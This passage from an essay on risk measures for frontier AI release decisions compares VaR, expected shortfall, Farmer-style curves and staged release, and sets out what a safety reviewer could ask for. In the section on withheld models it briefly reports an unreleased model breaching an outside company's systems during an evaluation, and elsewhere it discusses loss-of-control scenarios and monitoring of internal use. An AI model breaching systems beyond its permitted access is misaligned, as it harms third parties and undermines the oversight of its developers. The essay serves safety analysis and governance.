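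Other rules define serious harm differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI also publishes a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet European and Californian law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it sets the systemic risk threshold at more than 50 deaths or \$1 billion of property damage from one incident. An accident that killed 100 people would therefore count under the *Frontier Governance Framework* but not under the *Preparedness Framework*.

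Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers should estimate the probability and severity of harm, in words or numbers, and define risk tiers by capability. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note that developers must assess and mitigate the risk of losing control of a system. Anthropic's 2025 policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, called for a case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to "acceptable levels". Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026.

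OpenAI's leaders have since proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards required before a model passes each limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts how a text continues. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. The limits would still be capability thresholds even with a better measurement.

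The test fits better in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats such arguments as a goal and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Anyone who claims that a release is acceptably safe needs a rule for what is acceptable, and could show in the safety case whether the claim still holds under a different rule.

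### Probability limits and severity

Some researchers would replace judgement with a limit on the probability of failure. Under the procedure in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), an authority publicly sets the highest acceptable probability, $\delta$, and the range of inputs it applies to. The authority certifies a system only if an upper bound on its failure probability is no higher than $\delta$. Developers can calculate in advance how many tests they need.

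If a failure means a loss above some amount $h$, this rule is a VaR constraint:

$$P(L>h)\le\delta\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathrm{VaR}_{1-\delta}(L)\le h.$$

Like VaR, the rule does not account for how far a loss exceeds $h$. Putting a number on "sufficiently minimize" would create the same problem for OpenAI's definition of severe harm, because an accident that injured 5,000 people would count the same as one that injured 5 million.

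Nuclear engineers dealt with this by making the permitted probability depend on the size of the accident. In 1967, the British safety expert F. R. Farmer proposed plotting the probability of each reactor accident against the amount of radioactivity it would release, and setting a line that no accident should be above. On logarithmic axes, his line had a slope of −1.5, so an accident that released ten times as much radioactivity had to be about 32 times less likely. Nuclear regulators have since used similar curves and stepped limits.

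Applied to the total probability of exceeding each loss, the rule becomes

$$P(L>x)\le q\left(\frac{h}{x}\right)^a\quad\text{for every }x\ge h.$$

This sets a VaR limit at every level from $1-q$ upwards. Suppose the curve allows a 1% chance of losing 1000 and $a$ is 1.5. The known disaster under full release then just meets the limit. But a loss of 3 million may have a probability of at most one in 16 million, and the omitted event from the previous section has a probability of one in 100,000, which is about 160 times the limit.

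The slope determines whether the curve also limits expected shortfall. The worst distribution the curve permits has a Pareto tail with index $a$. With $a=1.5$, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases is at most 3000, three times the corresponding VaR. With $a=1$, the average has no limit unless losses are capped, because each tenfold range of losses can add the same amount to it. A regulator who wants to control expected shortfall therefore needs a slope steeper than −1 or a defensible cap.

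To show from trials alone that a loss of 3 million meets the steeper limit, a developer would need about 49 million trials in which no such loss occurs. Nuclear engineers instead combine the failure rates of components in an analysis of how accidents develop. An AI developer would need a comparable analysis, because without it nobody can check whether a system meets the standard set by the curve.

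Expected harm fully accounts for severity, but it doesn't distinguish between loss distributions with the same average. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) define AI risk as expected harm and divide a budget of it among a system's data, hardware and models. They demonstrate the method on an illustrative example.

### Proposals that use expected shortfall

Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, proposes separate limits on the probability of breaking a constraint and on ES. His method simulates the outcomes of each policy an AI system might follow, discards the policies that exceed either limit, and picks the one with the highest expected utility from the rest. Suppose the developer in the release example applies only the limit on ES at 95%:

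| Highest average loss allowed in the worst 5% | Choice |
|---|---|
| Below 12 | Withholding |
| 12 to just under 176 | Staged release |
| 176 or more | Full release |

The developer no longer has to choose between the mean and ES, but the limit now determines the result. A robustness test should therefore vary both the limit and the measure.

*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) scores industrial controllers by starting at 1 and subtracting 0.5 times the violation rate, 0.3 times the ES of the worst 5% of cases, and 0.2 times a scaled recovery time. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure, so a controller with no violations and instant recovery could pass with an ES as high as about 0.67. Good average performance can therefore offset a bad tail, and a separate limit on ES would prevent this. Changing the weights by 20% changed the failure rate among deployed controllers by about 1.2 percentage points. This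 is a small test of robustness to the choice of measure, but it does not show how many individual decisions changed.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter conditions. It assesses an AI agent together with the people who check its work. It uses one set of cases to look for the cheapest rule for sending work to a human reviewer that meets a reliability target, then fixes the rule and tests it on a separate set. An organisation that faces failures of very different severity can add a limit on ES, but it must fix the loss function, the tail level, the tolerance and the confidence level before it sees results from the second set. The system qualifies only if an upper confidence bound on ES is within the tolerance. Anyone who changes the rule after seeing those results needs new cases to test it.

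Fixing these choices in advance stops a developer from picking whichever measure gives the answer it wants. The confidence bound can also change the decision. Suppose 1,000 test records of staged release contain five disasters, each with a loss of 300. The estimated average loss in the worst 5% of cases is 12, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the disaster rate is 1.05%, which would raise that average to 47. Staged release would therefore meet a tolerance of 30 on the estimate but not on the bound.

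Without any recorded disasters, the bound depends on the largest possible loss, $B$. After $n$ clean tests, the disaster rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, which would raise the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by up to $60B/n$. If $B$ is 3 million and the tolerance is 50, the developer needs 3.6 million clean tests. An ES limit with a confidence bound is therefore practical for frequent, moderate failures, but when a catastrophe is possible, developers can rarely show by testing alone that a system meets the limit.

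Chatrath and colleagues applied their method to 16 agents and 750 cases in which an agent audits a patient's medical record. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 had nearly the same benchmark accuracy, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify at a reliability of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 of 29.6%. These figures treat every failure as equally severe and come from past records, so they are not field evidence that a limit on ES prevents large losses. The evidence for Duffey's rule comes from simulated stress tests.

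The audit results also depend on how often human reviewers are right. When nobody has measured this, Chatrath and colleagues report the lowest reviewer success rate at which the system would still qualify. For example, if an agent handles 70% of cases alone and gets 80% of them right, reviewers must get at least 67% of the others right to reach 76% overall, before allowing for sampling error. An organisation should not assume that reviewers will do this well, since a review of 106 studies cited by Chatrath and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

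### The losses of a withheld model

After internal tests, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI cites it as an example of a model held back because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. Withholding Astra was a delay that allowed further work, whereas the release example treats withholding as a final choice.

Free Press Journal reports that in July an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation. A model can therefore still cause losses when it is kept from the public. The risk grows when employees start using the model, because this gives it access to more of the internet, company code and internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's November post.

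Suppose internal use has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1000, independently of what happens outside the company. A developer that releases the model still uses it internally, so both kinds of release also carry this risk.

| Option | Mean payoff | Average payoff in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Full release, with internal use | 74.8 | −363 |
| Staged release, with internal use | 45.6 | −205 |
| No release, with internal use | −10 | −200 |
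| No release and no internal use | 0 | 0 |

Under ES at 95%, withholding a model that employees still use is now only slightly better than staged release, and would be worse if the internal risk were above about 1.6%. Taking the model out of use, an option missing from the original table, is better than both under this measure. A developer who compares staged release only with a payoff of zero may therefore be comparing it with something the company does not intend to do.

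Safeguards on internal use also have a cost. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing overhead. The developer should subtract such costs from the value of every option that needs the monitoring.

### When a staged release yields information

A staged release has value beyond its own payoff if it reveals faults before they can do greater damage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company applied the same idea to training in August, gathering evidence from smaller runs while the largest one remained on hold.

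Suppose the 1% chance of disaster under full release exists because there is a 1% chance that the system has a hidden fault. Full release is certain to expose the fault, while a staged release exposes it half the time. The developer starts with a staged release, stops if the fault appears, and otherwise releases fully. The expected loss from the fault then depends on how it first appears:

| Effect of the fault during staged release | Expected loss over both stages |
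|---|---|
| A harmless warning | 5 |
| A disaster that costs 300 | 6.5 |
| A disaster that costs 1000, as under full release | 10 |

Immediate full release also has an expected loss of 10. Staging therefore reduces the loss only if the first failure is smaller than a later one would have been, and the developer notices it in time and is willing to stop. In this example, a clean first stage only lowers the chance of a hidden fault from 1% to about 0.5%.

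Some failures can't be followed by a second attempt. OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track require that the harm be immediate or have no feasible remedy. Stix and colleagues classify losses of control by severity and how hard they are to stop. Deviations are relatively easy to contain. Other losses of control cause great damage, but people can still contain them, perhaps at great cost. In the worst case, humans go extinct and no one is left to learn from the failure.

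Limiting the number of users offers little protection if a single user or copy of the system could cause irreversible harm. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the access and authority that its task requires. A developer could therefore make the first stage safer, even with many users, by removing the system's internet access or requiring human approval for certain actions. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, cannot serve as a trial stage because the developer cannot recall them.

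### What a reviewer should ask for

A member of a safety committee, an outside auditor or a regulator could ask for the test as part of a safety case. Suppose the developer in the release example proposes staged release, and its directors want to allow for a disaster five to ten times as likely as the estimate. This corresponds to ES between 80% and 90%. The submission could then contain the following:

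| What the reviewer asks for | Answer in the release example |
|---|---|
| The family of measures, with reasons | ES between 80% and 90%, for the reason above |
| Switching points | Full release is best below 73% and withholding above 92.7% |
| Tail models tried | With the same tail index for both kinds of release, staged release is best from 1.5 to 3, but withholding overtakes it under ES at 90% if the index is below about 1.3 |
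| Omitted events considered | If only a release could cause a loss of 3 million, withholding is better under ES at 90% once the loss has a probability above one in 1.9 million under staged release |
| The finding that would change the decision | A disaster rate under staged release above 0.94%, which makes withholding better under ES at 90% |

The reviewer should look most closely at the reasons for choosing the family of risk measures, because a developer can make almost any option pass by choosing the measures after seeing the results. The submission should therefore state when the developer fixed the measures. It should also list all the options, including taking the model out of use, and state whose losses the figures include.

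The weakest part of this proposal is that it omits a possible loss of 3 million. Staged release is best under every risk measure in the chosen family only if the chance of that loss is below one in 1.9 million. No feasible trial could show that the chance is this low, so the reviewer should ask the developer for an independent safety argument or a physical limit on the damage.

The reviewer can check the last row against the test records. Five disasters in 1,000 trials are compatible with a rate of up to 1.05%, so the records do not yet rule out a rate above 0.94%, which would reverse the decision. Ten disasters in 2,000 trials would lower the upper limit to about 0.85%. The reviewer could ask for another 1,000 trials, in a controlled setting where a disaster does no real harm, before approving the staged release.
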